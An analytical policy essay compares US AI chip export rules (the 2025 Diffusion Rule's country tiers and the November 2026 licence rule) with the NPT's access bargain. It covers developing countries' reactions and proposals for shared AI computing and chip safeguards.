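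The best evidence that states acted on principle comes from cases where they had little to gain. Countries with no prospect of enriching uranium objected to fuel offers that required them to renounce enrichment. In 1995 South Africa, which had dismantled its own bombs a few years earlier, supported making the treaty permanent while pressing for disarmament commitments. Both cases suggest that governments judged the rules partly by whether they were fair, though loyalty to other non-aligned states and South Africa's wish for standing abroad could also explain them. On this evidence, promised access made it easier for governments to defend the treaty at home and to one another. There is much less evidence that it persuaded a government that wanted nuclear weapons to give them up.

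## Country tiers in the United States rules on AI chip exports

The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips through its own regulations, which other governments did not negotiate or sign. From 2022 these controls aimed mainly at China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended them to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. The rule barred the lowest tier from buying the chips, let the highest tier buy them almost freely, and offered the middle tier more chips in return for security commitments. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The regulation that rescinded it also introduced licence requirements for five countries that had not needed licences before.

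### The three tiers of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses AI chip exports, set out its rule and reasoning in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Developers build the most capable AI models by running thousands of advanced chips for months, so BIS concluded that it could influence where companies trained the best models by limiting where large clusters of chips went. It also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a model needs to produce anything useful, if the developer had not published them and had used at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training.

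The rule treated destinations in three ways:

- Eighteen could buy almost freely: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Their companies needed no licence, but had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders or rent them out for training the most advanced models.
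- Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo stayed under the existing restrictions, with a presumption that BIS would refuse a licence. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, lists 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
- All other countries could buy up to a cap.

The middle tier included India, Israel, Singapore and Brazil, but also 17 of the European Union's 27 members and 19 of NATO's 32. Licence requirements also depended on where a company had its headquarters, so a Polish company would have needed a licence for a data centre in Berlin, while a German company would not.

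BIS said it chose the eighteen countries because their governments had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology and their firms worked in an "ecosystem" that would encourage them to use AI in the common security interests of the United States and its allies. A government can meet the first standard by passing and enforcing laws, but the second depends on how American officials view the country. The rule also contained no procedure for applying to join the top tier. Poland could therefore copy everything Germany had done and still have no claim to the same terms, which made the rule closer to discrimination than to differentiation under the test used earlier for the nuclear suppliers.

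### How much a middle-tier country could buy

BIS set the cap in total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Each middle-tier country had an allocation of 790 million TPP, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s.

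That figure covered all the chips BIS licensed to the country from 2025 to the end of 2027, so it was not an annual quota. Other routes had limits of their own:

| Route | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H100s | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 | Any one eligible buyer, without a licence |
| Country allocation | 790 million for 2025–27 | 50,000 | All buyers in a country who needed a licence |
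| Allocation after a government agreement | Up to 1.58 billion for 2025–27 | 100,000 | The same buyers |
| National validated end user | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | One approved company in one country |
| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's own computing power in any one country outside the top tier | Depends on the company | Approved companies from the United States and the top tier |

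The country allocation did not depend on population. It came to roughly 35 H100s per million people for India and about a thousand times as many for Estonia. An applicant needed a firm purchase order, and BIS would refuse further applications once it had licensed a country's full allocation. The rule gave the country's government no say in which buyers got the chips.

The cap would hardly have affected a hospital or university wanting a few hundred chips, because it could use the small-order exception. BIS counted only licensed chips, so these orders did not use up the country's allocation. The cap did affect companies and governments that wanted large data centres, and the rule encouraged them to become approved companies. An approved company's limit rose eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, while the country's allocation stayed the same. By 2027 one approved company could have held more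 than six times the default allocation of the country it was in. BIS said it had set the company limits about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

The universal route favoured large American cloud companies. A company with computing power equal to a million H100s could have placed the equivalent of 70,000 in a single middle-tier country, more than that country's whole default allocation. It could have placed at most 250,000 outside the top tier in total, and would have had to keep at least half its computing power in the United States. Many middle-tier countries could therefore have ended up with large data centres that foreign companies owned and could relocate.

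BIS also stressed that published model weights stayed free of controls and that anyone could still use the most advanced models over the internet through the developer's interface. This resembles Robert Zarate's reading of Article IV, under which suppliers may withhold a technology as long as they share its benefits. A middle-tier country could have used the best models without having the means to train them, much as a country that buys reactor fuel can generate electricity without having centrifuges. It would also have depended on the developer continuing to sell the service.

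### What a middle-tier state had to do for more

A government could double its country's allocation by giving the United States assurances that it would protect the chips. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), these agreements would align the country's efforts on export controls, technology security and clean energy with American ones. The rule didn't specify what the assurances had to contain to be sufficient. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), the official list of countries, had a heading for governments that had given such assurances, but listed no countries under it.

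The demands on approved companies were much more specific. Among other things, a company had to:

- meet the security standard that the American government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, with an accredited outside assessor certifying this every year
- have no ties to military or intelligence bodies of concern, and stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies in the barred tier
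- follow American limits on investment in Chinese technology, even if the company was not American
- report its chips to BIS twice a year and open its records to on-site review
- get permission before training a model above the 10²⁶ threshold outside the top tier

An applicant for national status also had to explain how it could verify that its chips had not left the country. BIS suggested "ping times", the delay before a machine answers a signal from a secure server nearby. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond must be within about 100 km of the server, because the signal has to travel there and back. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, since congestion can also delay a signal.

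These conditions resembled nuclear safeguards in some ways, because they included accounts, inspections and a check that material stayed where it should. But an approved company's status also depended on its government. Under one part of the rule, the United States "may" seek assurances from the government before approving a company through the national route, but another part made a government-to-government arrangement a condition of eligibility. If either government ended the arrangement, the company could lose its status regardless of its own record. BIS promised to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days "as appropriate", but set no deadline for national ones.

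The rule only partly fit the definition of an access bargain. The basic cap was just a restriction, since middle-tier states had made no commitments and BIS asked for none. The offer to double the allocation was an access bargain, though a vague one. Any middle-tier government could seek the increase, but had to accept duties in return. The approved-company routes offered the largest amounts, but mostly to companies rather than states.

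### From tiers to separate deals

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to prepare for most of the rule, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime and promised a replacement "in the future"; the replacement took eighteen months.

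The rule stayed in the published regulations throughout, and Pillsbury, a law firm, describes companies having to judge the risk themselves. BIS was still clearing up the confusion in 2026. An older requirement covered sales anywhere in the world to companies based in China and other embargoed places. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement into a new part of the regulations, and exporters asked whether it had lapsed too. BIS answered that it had not, in guidance that Holland & Knight (2026) summarised in June.

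Non-enforcement benefited most middle-tier countries, at least for the moment. The older controls required licences for about 40 countries, so many of the countries facing a cap could keep buying chips without a licence. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were among those that still needed licences. On the day of the announcement, President Trump was in Riyadh at the start of a Gulf tour, during which he promoted large AI projects in both countries, including a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi.

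In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. A GB300 has well over twice the TPP of an H100, so either company's share would have exceeded the old allocation for its whole country. Under the 2025 rule, an approved company could have held a broadly similar amount by then. The main difference is that the rule would have let a company in Kenya or Chile apply on published terms, whereas after May 2025 countries that needed licences had to negotiate with Washington for access on this scale. The Gulf deals were therefore closer to side payments than to an access bargain.

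The administration also sought to increase AI exports. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* describes the programme that the Commerce Department announced on 21 October 2025 under an executive order of that July. The department would choose "full-stack" packages of hardware, models and applications and promote them abroad. The programme aimed to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from foreign adversaries. It offers official help with purchases but does not entitle any country to chips.

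Some sales were part of wider trade deals. Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations* reports that Malaysian firms committed to buy about $150 billion worth of American semiconductors, aerospace equipment and data-centre equipment over five years, in a package that lowered American tariffs on Malaysian goods. This commitment didn't exempt Malaysia from the new licence requirement of November 2026.

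BIS loosened its policy towards China in the same period. It had previously presumed it would refuse applications to export certain chips there, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some of them eligible for case-by-case review. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) names the Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X, and sets security requirements for their export. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, the chip usually used to illustrate the 2025 caps.

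In March 2026 American officials considered a draft rule that would have tied large chip orders to investment in the United States instead of to how well the buyer secured the chips. Investment does nothing to stop a buyer from passing chips to China, so the condition would have been hard to defend as a security measure. It would also have favoured rich states, such as those in the Gulf, over poorer ones with equally good controls. The draft never took effect, and the regulation that replaced the Diffusion Rule took another approach. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), which reviews the period to mid-2026, describes a broader shift towards using export controls as a tool of foreign policy rather than mainly for national security.

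### The rule of November 2026

BIS released the replacement on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The stated purpose of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* is to prevent buyers from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The rule deletes the three tiers, the country allocations, the approval scheme for data centres, the small-order exception and the controls on model weights.

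The United States also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The National Law Review (2026) reports that BIS will decide applications case by case, weighing American security and foreign policy, how well the country's export controls work, and how far the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement. Singapore's government said it was studying the measure, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

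Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company building the same data centre needs one. The risk that chips will leave Malaysia may well be lower when American prosecutors can easily reach their owner. But the exemption gives American companies an advantage over local competitors and leaves the host country with less control over the computing power on its territory.

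The UAE has better terms. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says that most sales there need a licence, which BIS reviews with a presumption of approval, and that buyers on a preapproved list need none. It says these terms preserve the favourable treatment the UAE received when BIS amended its country groups in July 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), however, calls the UAE's licence requirement new. The two accounts are probably compatible, because the July change may have removed the old basis for requiring licences, and BIS would then have had to replace it.

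The rule's other main control requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China, Macau or other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP, the computing power of about 760 H100s.

A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says the commerce secretary can add countries to the five after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Neither Legal 500 nor the National Law Review describes a way for a country to get off the list. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department also said it could respond to countries that tolerate evasion by restricting imports and blacklisting companies.

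BIS may still revise these terms and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, but companies have to comply in the meantime. Law firms writing at the end of November 2026 reported no amendments.

Although the tiers were rescinded, the regulations still distinguish the countries that have needed licences since 2023, the five new ones, the UAE, and the countries that need no licence. Holland & Knight points out that they also distinguish between chip designers. Designers based in certain allied countries can qualify as "authorised", which makes it easier for factories to deliver their most advanced chips, while those in Israel cannot and need individual approval. For Kenya, Poland or India, the current rule is less restrictive than the 2025 cap because it sets no ceiling on their purchases. For Malaysia or Brazil it may be worse, since the cap came with a presumption that BIS would approve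 the first 50,000 chips.

BIS's published terms for Malaysia also look similar to those for China. BIS reviews H200 sales to both countries case by case, though under different standards, and its policy on the newest chips is much stricter for China. The Malaysian government could reasonably ask why a policy meant to keep chips from China subjects Malaysian companies to the same kind of review.

### The five questions put to the chip rules and the treaty

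| | AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Rule of November 2026 | NPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is promised? | A presumption of approval up to a fixed amount, and more by agreement | Case-by-case review for five countries; a presumption of approval for the UAE | Freedom to pursue peaceful nuclear work, and an undertaking to facilitate exchange |
| To whom? | Middle-tier countries and approved companies | Companies applying for a licence | Every party |
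| On what condition? | None beyond ordinary licensing for the basic cap; security standards or government assurances for more | American interests, the country's export controls and its help with enforcement | No nuclear weapons, and safeguards for non-nuclear-weapon states |
| Who decides? | BIS, with other American departments | BIS, with other American departments | Each supplier on its own sales; the IAEA on compliance with safeguards |
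| What remedy exists? | An appeal within the Commerce Department for a refused applicant; none for a country | The same | Complaint at review conferences, which work by consensus, or withdrawal |

The chip rules bind companies whether or not their governments agree, whereas the NPT binds only governments that signed it. BIS also claims jurisdiction over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the rules reach far beyond American borders. Since the United States can restrict sales without other governments' consent, it has less need to offer a bargain than the countries that negotiated the NPT had. Because a middle-tier country has made no promise under the rules, its compliance doesn't show whether it thinks they are legitimate.

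The chip rules are more fairly compared with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, which the suppliers also wrote themselves. But changing those guidelines requires the agreement of 48 governments, and buyers can cite a treaty under which peaceful trade should continue, while countries affected by the chip rules have nothing similar. The preamble to the 2025 rule supported spreading the benefits of AI in health and education but created no right to them. BIS promised to review the allocations every year but set none beyond 2027, so data centre owners making long-term investments could not know how many chips they would be able to add in 2028.

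This difference is easy to exaggerate. The right in Article IV has not stopped suppliers from refusing enrichment technology or rewriting contracts, as happened to India at Tarapur. It gives a refused state an argument that other governments have already accepted in principle, which has some diplomatic value but does not secure a supply of fuel.

The two systems also judge buyers differently. Under the NPT, a non-nuclear-weapon state opens its material to inspectors, and their findings affect how suppliers treat it. Under the 2025 rule, a buyer's treatment depended first on how much Washington trusted its country, and only then on the buyer's own behaviour. A careful company in Portugal therefore started with a cap that a careless company in Spain did not face. The rule's approval scheme for data centres was the part most like safeguards, because it let a company earn more chips by accepting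 checks. The 2026 rule abolished the scheme. Some of the idea survives in the UAE's preapproved list, and BIS will consider the five countries' export controls in its decisions, but no published standard entitles those countries to a licence if they meet it.

Neither chip rule created a body where a country could contest its treatment. An exporter that BIS refuses can appeal to a senior official in the same department. Anyone, including a foreign government, can comment on a new rule, but American law exempts export controls from the usual duty to consult the public before a rule takes effect. BIS invited comments after issuing the rule in January 2025, and it did the same in November 2026. NPT review conferences are a weak forum for such disputes, but they oblige suppliers to hear complaints and answer them in front of other governments.

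### Washington's reasons and its critics

The American case for controlling chip exports beyond China begins with diversion. BIS cites public reports that Chinese companies bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries without controls. A&O Shearman adds that Chinese companies could legally rent such chips in foreign data centres, including in Southeast Asia. If BIS controlled only direct sales to China, buyers could go through a third country, which is a strong reason to check buyers outside China and ask their governments to help.

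The risk of diversion is a weaker argument for a cap on most of the world. A country that never diverted a chip would have had the same cap of 50,000 chips as one where smugglers operated openly. The cap makes more sense given BIS's other aims. BIS wanted the largest training clusters to stay in the United States and a few allied countries, and it named American technological leadership as a security interest in its own right. Critics who suspect that the rule was partly meant to keep a commercial lead can therefore quote the rule itself, though BIS saw no conflict between that aim and security.

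Washington can also argue that it had to move quickly. BIS said leading developers were making their models several times larger each year. The NPT took years to negotiate, and the nuclear suppliers did not require safeguards on all of a buyer's plants until 1992, eighteen years after India's test. A similar delay with chips would have let several generations of AI models spread before the rules were in place. A single government can write a rule in months and correct it when the technology changes. The record since 2025 partly undermines this argument, because the first rule never operated and the second took eighteen months to appear.

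Scarce chips also give the United States leverage. Under the 2025 rule, governments and companies that wanted more than the basic amount would have had a reason to tighten their customs checks and secure their data centres, which few would otherwise have done at their own expense. BIS said the allocations should encourage companies to qualify for approval. This was the best idea in the rule, but nobody knows whether it would have worked, because enforcement never began. Separate deals can obtain similar commitments, as the security terms for G42 and Humain suggest, but the next country can learn little from them about what it would have to do.

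The Commerce Department itself criticized the rule in May 2025, saying it would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The last criticism also applies to the 2026 rule, though to fewer countries. The five countries it names may feel even more insulted than the well over one hundred that would have faced a cap under the earlier rule.

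Another objection is that buyers will turn to Chinese chips, leaving the United States with fewer sales and less influence. The strength of this objection depends on whether China can make enough good chips to export, which may change quickly. Washington has also tried to deter buyers from making that switch. On the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating American export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A government that turns to Chinese chips to avoid needing American permission may therefore still risk American penalties.

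The most practical objection concerns enforcement. American officials can't watch every warehouse in Johor or São Paulo, so they need local customs officers and police to report missing chips. BIS acknowledges this by considering a country's cooperation when it reviews licences. A government that receives more chips for better controls has a reason to look for smugglers. Under the 2026 rule, however, reports from one of the five countries might mainly confirm that the country is risky, which would give its government a reason to look less hard unless BIS shows that cooperation makes licences easier to get.

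## Developing countries' objections to chip controls and proposals for an AI access bargain

The governments most affected by American chip controls have mostly offered to cooperate. Within two weeks of the November 2026 rule, Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia had promised inspections or tighter enforcement, and Brazil had set up a task force to measure the rule's effects. Their statements are much milder than the Non-Aligned Movement's papers on nuclear trade, but still include complaints that Washington may deny their countries chips, ranks countries and companies unequally, keeps changing its rules, and gives the affected countries no say. Promising these countries chips would address the first complaint but do little about the others.

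### What governments have said and done

Few officials say the United States is refusing them chips outright. Brazil's government said the measure requires authorisation and is not a ban, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, made the same point in *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026), a report by the news site JawaPos. Both governments spoke within days of the rule taking effect, so they had almost no licence decisions to object to.

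They do worry about losing supply. CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* reports that Indonesia's government communications agency asked for technical talks that would "support continued access" for legitimate commercial use. Some suppliers may already be cautious. Asked about reports that manufacturing partners had stopped shipping to Indonesia, Hafid said no company had formally told her ministry that it had. The economic damage would probably be modest even for Malaysia, which CIMB Bank thinks has the most to lose in South-east Asia. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports the bank's worst case, in which a six-month disruption to data centres and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction would take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's growth in 2027.

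Rich countries have also complained about how the United States ranks them. When it dropped its three tiers in May 2025, the European Commission said EU members should be able to buy advanced chips without limits, because selling to them was an economic opportunity for the United States and posed no security risk. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* also reports strong opposition from countries in the lower tiers. In November 2026, Hafid reminded Washington that Indonesia was "also a friend of the US" and had always been non-aligned, according to The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026).

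In Brazil, the complaint about rank concerns companies. ABES, an association of about 2,000 software and technology firms, objects that Brazilian companies now need licences while the local subsidiaries of American cloud companies do not. This is discrimination in the sense used earlier for the nuclear suppliers, because a Brazilian company would have to come under American ownership to get the exemption and can't earn it by securing its data centre better. Exame reports that Washington does not accuse Brazil of deliberately diverting chips to China. American officials cited the rapid growth of Brazil's data centres and the presence of Huawei's cloud business there.

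For investors, the constant changes may be worse than any single rule. Between January 2025 and November 2026 the United States published a cap on chip exports to most of the world, dropped it, drafted a replacement, withdrew the draft and then imposed licence requirements on five countries. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, the withdrawn draft would have given quick approval to orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Medium-sized projects would have needed advance permission and American inspections. Companies wanting 200,000 or more chips in one country would have had to meet the investment condition, and their orders would also have required talks between governments.

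Four days after the Commerce Department announced the November rule, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. The Jakarta Post editorial *Chip diplomacy* (2026) warned that Indonesia could become "collateral damage" in the US rivalry with China. If Trump carried out the threat, Indonesian companies would need licences, and the American companies that don't need them would have a reason to build at home instead.

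The lack of a say also has practical consequences. Washington is relying on Malaysia to help enforce a rule that Malaysia did not write, but Malaysia lacks the basic information to do so. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December that his officials did not know who was importing the chips and that he had asked the United States for a list. The Straits Times explains in *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* that without one, customs officers can't check whether buyers later ship the equipment elsewhere. In Indonesia, a deputy minister had complained in July that other countries were weaponising technology chokepoints, according to Juwita (2026), in *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says*.

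Most of these governments are nevertheless helping. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country does not enforce other states' export controls but would act against companies that use Singapore to evade them, and would let American officials check its data centres. Singapore's role has caused confusion partly because the country accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales while only about 1% of the chips were in use there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Most of the chips went straight to other destinations. Malaysia introduced its own permit requirement for exports of American AI chips in July 2025. Indonesia now wants data centre operators to know who their customers are and what those customers use the computers for.

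India and the UAE have mainly bargained. In February 2025, a month after the tiers appeared, Prime Minister Narendra Modi and Trump issued a joint statement promising cooperation on access to AI processors and a plan for American AI infrastructure in India. The UAE offered money, and Tom's Hardware reports that export licences for the UAE and Saudi Arabia required them to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent at home. Poorer countries could not afford such terms on a large scale.

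Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has been the most explicit about the limits of what his country will accept. He told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American requirement that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, but would not let Washington stop Chinese companies from investing and producing for their own markets. He was probably describing separate trade talks, since the November rule covers chips going to Malaysia rather than chips made there. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its semiconductor industry.

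That remark makes it hard to interpret the general willingness to comply. Officials in Brazil told Folha de Pernambuco (*Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*) that they had not ruled out contesting the rule, but also that American control of the chip supply gives Washington great influence. Under Hurd's distinction, this is compliance for gain or from weakness, which tells us little about whether these governments think the rule is legitimate. Governments that expect to need a licence soon also have good reason not to state their view.

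China has tried to benefit from this dissatisfaction. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 criticised technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. These offers address the complaints about rank and having no say, but they are vaguer about supply. China has offered training, cooperation and openly published models, but it has not committed to deliver any set amount of computing power, and a government that received less than it expected would have nobody to appeal to.

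### The Cray supercomputer and India's own machine

Indian engineers and officials have an older case in mind when they discuss technology denial. In the mid-1980s India asked to buy a Cray X-MP/24, then one of the world's fastest computers, for research and monsoon forecasting. American officials refused to sell that model because they worried that India, which was outside the NPT, might use it to design nuclear weapons or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. Washington then approved a smaller Cray, the X-MP/14, for weather forecasting, a fact many retellings omit. It was running in Delhi by the end of the decade.

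India also decided to build its own supercomputer. In 1988 the government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing under the engineer Vijay Bhatkar and gave it about three years to build one. The centre unveiled the PARAM 8000 in 1991. A Cray used a few very fast processors, whereas the PARAM divided each problem among many small ones working at the same time. These were transputers, British chips that India could import.

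The refusal gave India's government a reason to pay for a domestic machine and gave the engineers a national cause. It also pushed them towards a design that used only parts they could buy. A country refused the best processors can still design AI systems this way. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) quotes researchers who expect companies without the best chips to look for ways to use larger numbers of weaker ones.

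India's case does not establish the popular lesson that denial produces self-reliance. Engineers at its national aeronautical laboratory had already built a small parallel computer by 1986, so India might have developed such machines anyway. It also had a large pool of engineers and a government willing to wait, and the refusal came just as cheap processors were making parallel machines practical. Countries that were refused a computer and built nothing get little attention. Learning how often denial leads to a domestic industry would require counting them too, and comparing all the countries that were refused with similar ones that could buy freely.

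India also did not become self-reliant in making processors, which is the hardest part of building an AI cluster today. The PARAM's builders designed their computer around imported processors. The Chinese company DeepSeek is a similar case. Gomes cites its R1 model, released in January 2025, as evidence that export controls alone could not stop a highly capable model from emerging. But DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on Nvidia chips made to comply with earlier American limits. In both cases, skilled engineers got a lot out of hardware they could still import, which is weak evidence about what a country could do if it could import none.

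### Where AI computing is

AI computing is very concentrated. A 2024 survey by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, reported by Gomes, found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, and only 30 of those countries had AI chips in them. Roughly five in six UN member states therefore had no AI chips in public cloud data centres. The United States and China together had 49 cloud regions (groups of data centres that a provider runs as one location) with AI chips, and all other countries combined had 52.

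The imbalance is greater when measured by computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%, leaving roughly a tenth for all other countries. The exact shares are uncertain because Epoch's list covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese companies in particular may not disclose their clusters.

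The geographic distribution of data centres is also changing quickly. Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. Indonesia attracted $10.7 billion in a category made up largely of data centres. But a data centre in Johor does not necessarily give Malaysians much computing power. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said that the largest operators there are mostly Western and use the capacity mainly for their own needs. Counting computing power by location would therefore include machines in Malaysia's total that its government and companies can't direct. The American exemption for American-owned data centres is likely to widen the gap between the computing power located in Malaysia and the amount Malaysians control.

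### Proposals for an exchange

Several researchers have proposed giving countries access to AI on agreed terms. The proposals differ mainly in what a country would receive, which might be chips, time on someone else's computers, finished models or money.

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), raise the possibility of conditional access modelled on the NPT. Governments would accept limits on dangerous AI and receive help with its beneficial uses. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's programme, is a fuller version of this idea. As summarised by Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, its members would make three commitments:

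- to regulate the development of the most capable AI at home
- to share AI's benefits broadly
- to restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to states that do not take part

Applied to AI chips, Verdier's model of the NPT implies that sharing benefits raises the reward for joining and withholding chips raises the penalty for staying outside. Members could therefore make others join by withholding a lot and sharing very little. Hatz notes the related criticism that a "club" of advanced states could deepen the division between countries, as critics say the nuclear rules have done.

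Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is more specific about inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts with national laws that would require developers to assess the risks of very large training runs beforehand, protect their systems against theft, report how they use their data centres and submit models for testing. An International AI Agency would then check whether each country's rules met a common standard. Like the IAEA, it would both spread benefits and monitor safeguards. Only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced chips.

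Belfield would introduce the chip agreement in stages:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, which goes into a registry.
2. Owners record every transfer, and auditors check a random selection.
3. Manufacturers add hardware features that help with verification.
4. Exporting states use the agreement to back up the agency's safeguards.

The first stage would give Johari the list he asked for. The agreement would also handle the ranking of countries better than the American tiers did, because any country could qualify by doing what certified countries had done. The certificate might still be a heavy burden for a small state. Kenya has no company training frontier models, yet it would need an approved regulatory system to import the best chips for any purpose. The agency could offer such countries a short model law, as the IAEA offers simplified safeguards to states with little nuclear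 material.

If countries shared computing power, they would not each need to buy their own chips. In 2024 a UN advisory body on AI recommended a global fund to help poorer countries obtain computing power, training and data. India already does something similar at home. By late 2025 its government had pooled about 38,000 AI chips for researchers and start-ups to use at subsidised prices. An international version would be expensive. The 2025 rule would have allowed one middle-tier country 50,000 chips. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, that many would cost $1.5 billion, excluding buildings and electricity, and their owners would have to replace them every few years.

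*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues, treats shared computing as one of three options. The other two are for developers to share access to finished AI systems and for governments to distribute part of the income from selling them. The best option depends on the aim. A government that wants better hospitals soon may accept cheap access to a foreign model, whereas one that wants technological independence will prefer chips, data and training. Money is the most flexible option, but the recipient may not be able to buy chips with it if suppliers refuse to sell.

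Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, favours models with published weights, which a country can download and run on its own hardware. No foreign provider could then cut off its access. To limit misuse, he would build checks into the chips, so that operators could prove what kind of work a data centre was running, and would create an international body with functions like the IAEA's. The checks would take years to spread, because the chips already in use don't have them.

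The table applies the five questions to these proposals. Several are only outlines, so some answers are inferences from how the scheme would have to work.

| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement | Shared computing fund | Shared models or income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is promised? | A broad share of AI's benefits | Permission to import the most advanced chips | Computing time or subsidised chips | Use of AI systems, or part of the revenue |
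| To whom? | Participating states | Countries with certified rules | Mainly poorer countries | Mainly poorer countries |
| On what condition? | Regulating advanced AI and helping to deny inputs to outsiders | Meeting the agency's safeguards | Acceptable use of the computers | Possibly none, or safety terms |
| Who decides? | The participating states | The agency on certificates, exporting states on sales | The fund's board and its donors | Developers and their governments |
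| What remedy exists? | Complaint or withdrawal | A certificate to cite against a refusal | None if donors stop paying | None, though nobody can take back published weights |

Like Article IV, the proposals are weakest on remedies. A certificate would help a refused country argue its case, but it would not require Nvidia to supply chips. An international agency could add a remedy modeled on the nuclear fuel bank by owning a computing cluster in a neutral country and promising time on it to any qualified state whose supplier had cut it off. Unlike uranium, though, the chips would lose much of their value within a few years, so the agency would depend for replacements on the same suppliers whose cutoffs it was meant to insure against.

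### Whether the nuclear comparison holds

Critics of these proposals argue that AI is too unlike nuclear technology. Hatz lists their main points: AI has uses across the whole economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies lead its development, experts disagree about its risks, and it changes quickly. She replies that researchers can learn from nuclear history even if the two technologies are not closely similar, because failures are instructive too and past proposals widen the range of ideas people take seriously. This is a good defence of studying the comparison, but anyone who wants to copy the NPT's exchange also has to show that the conditions that made it workable hold for AI.

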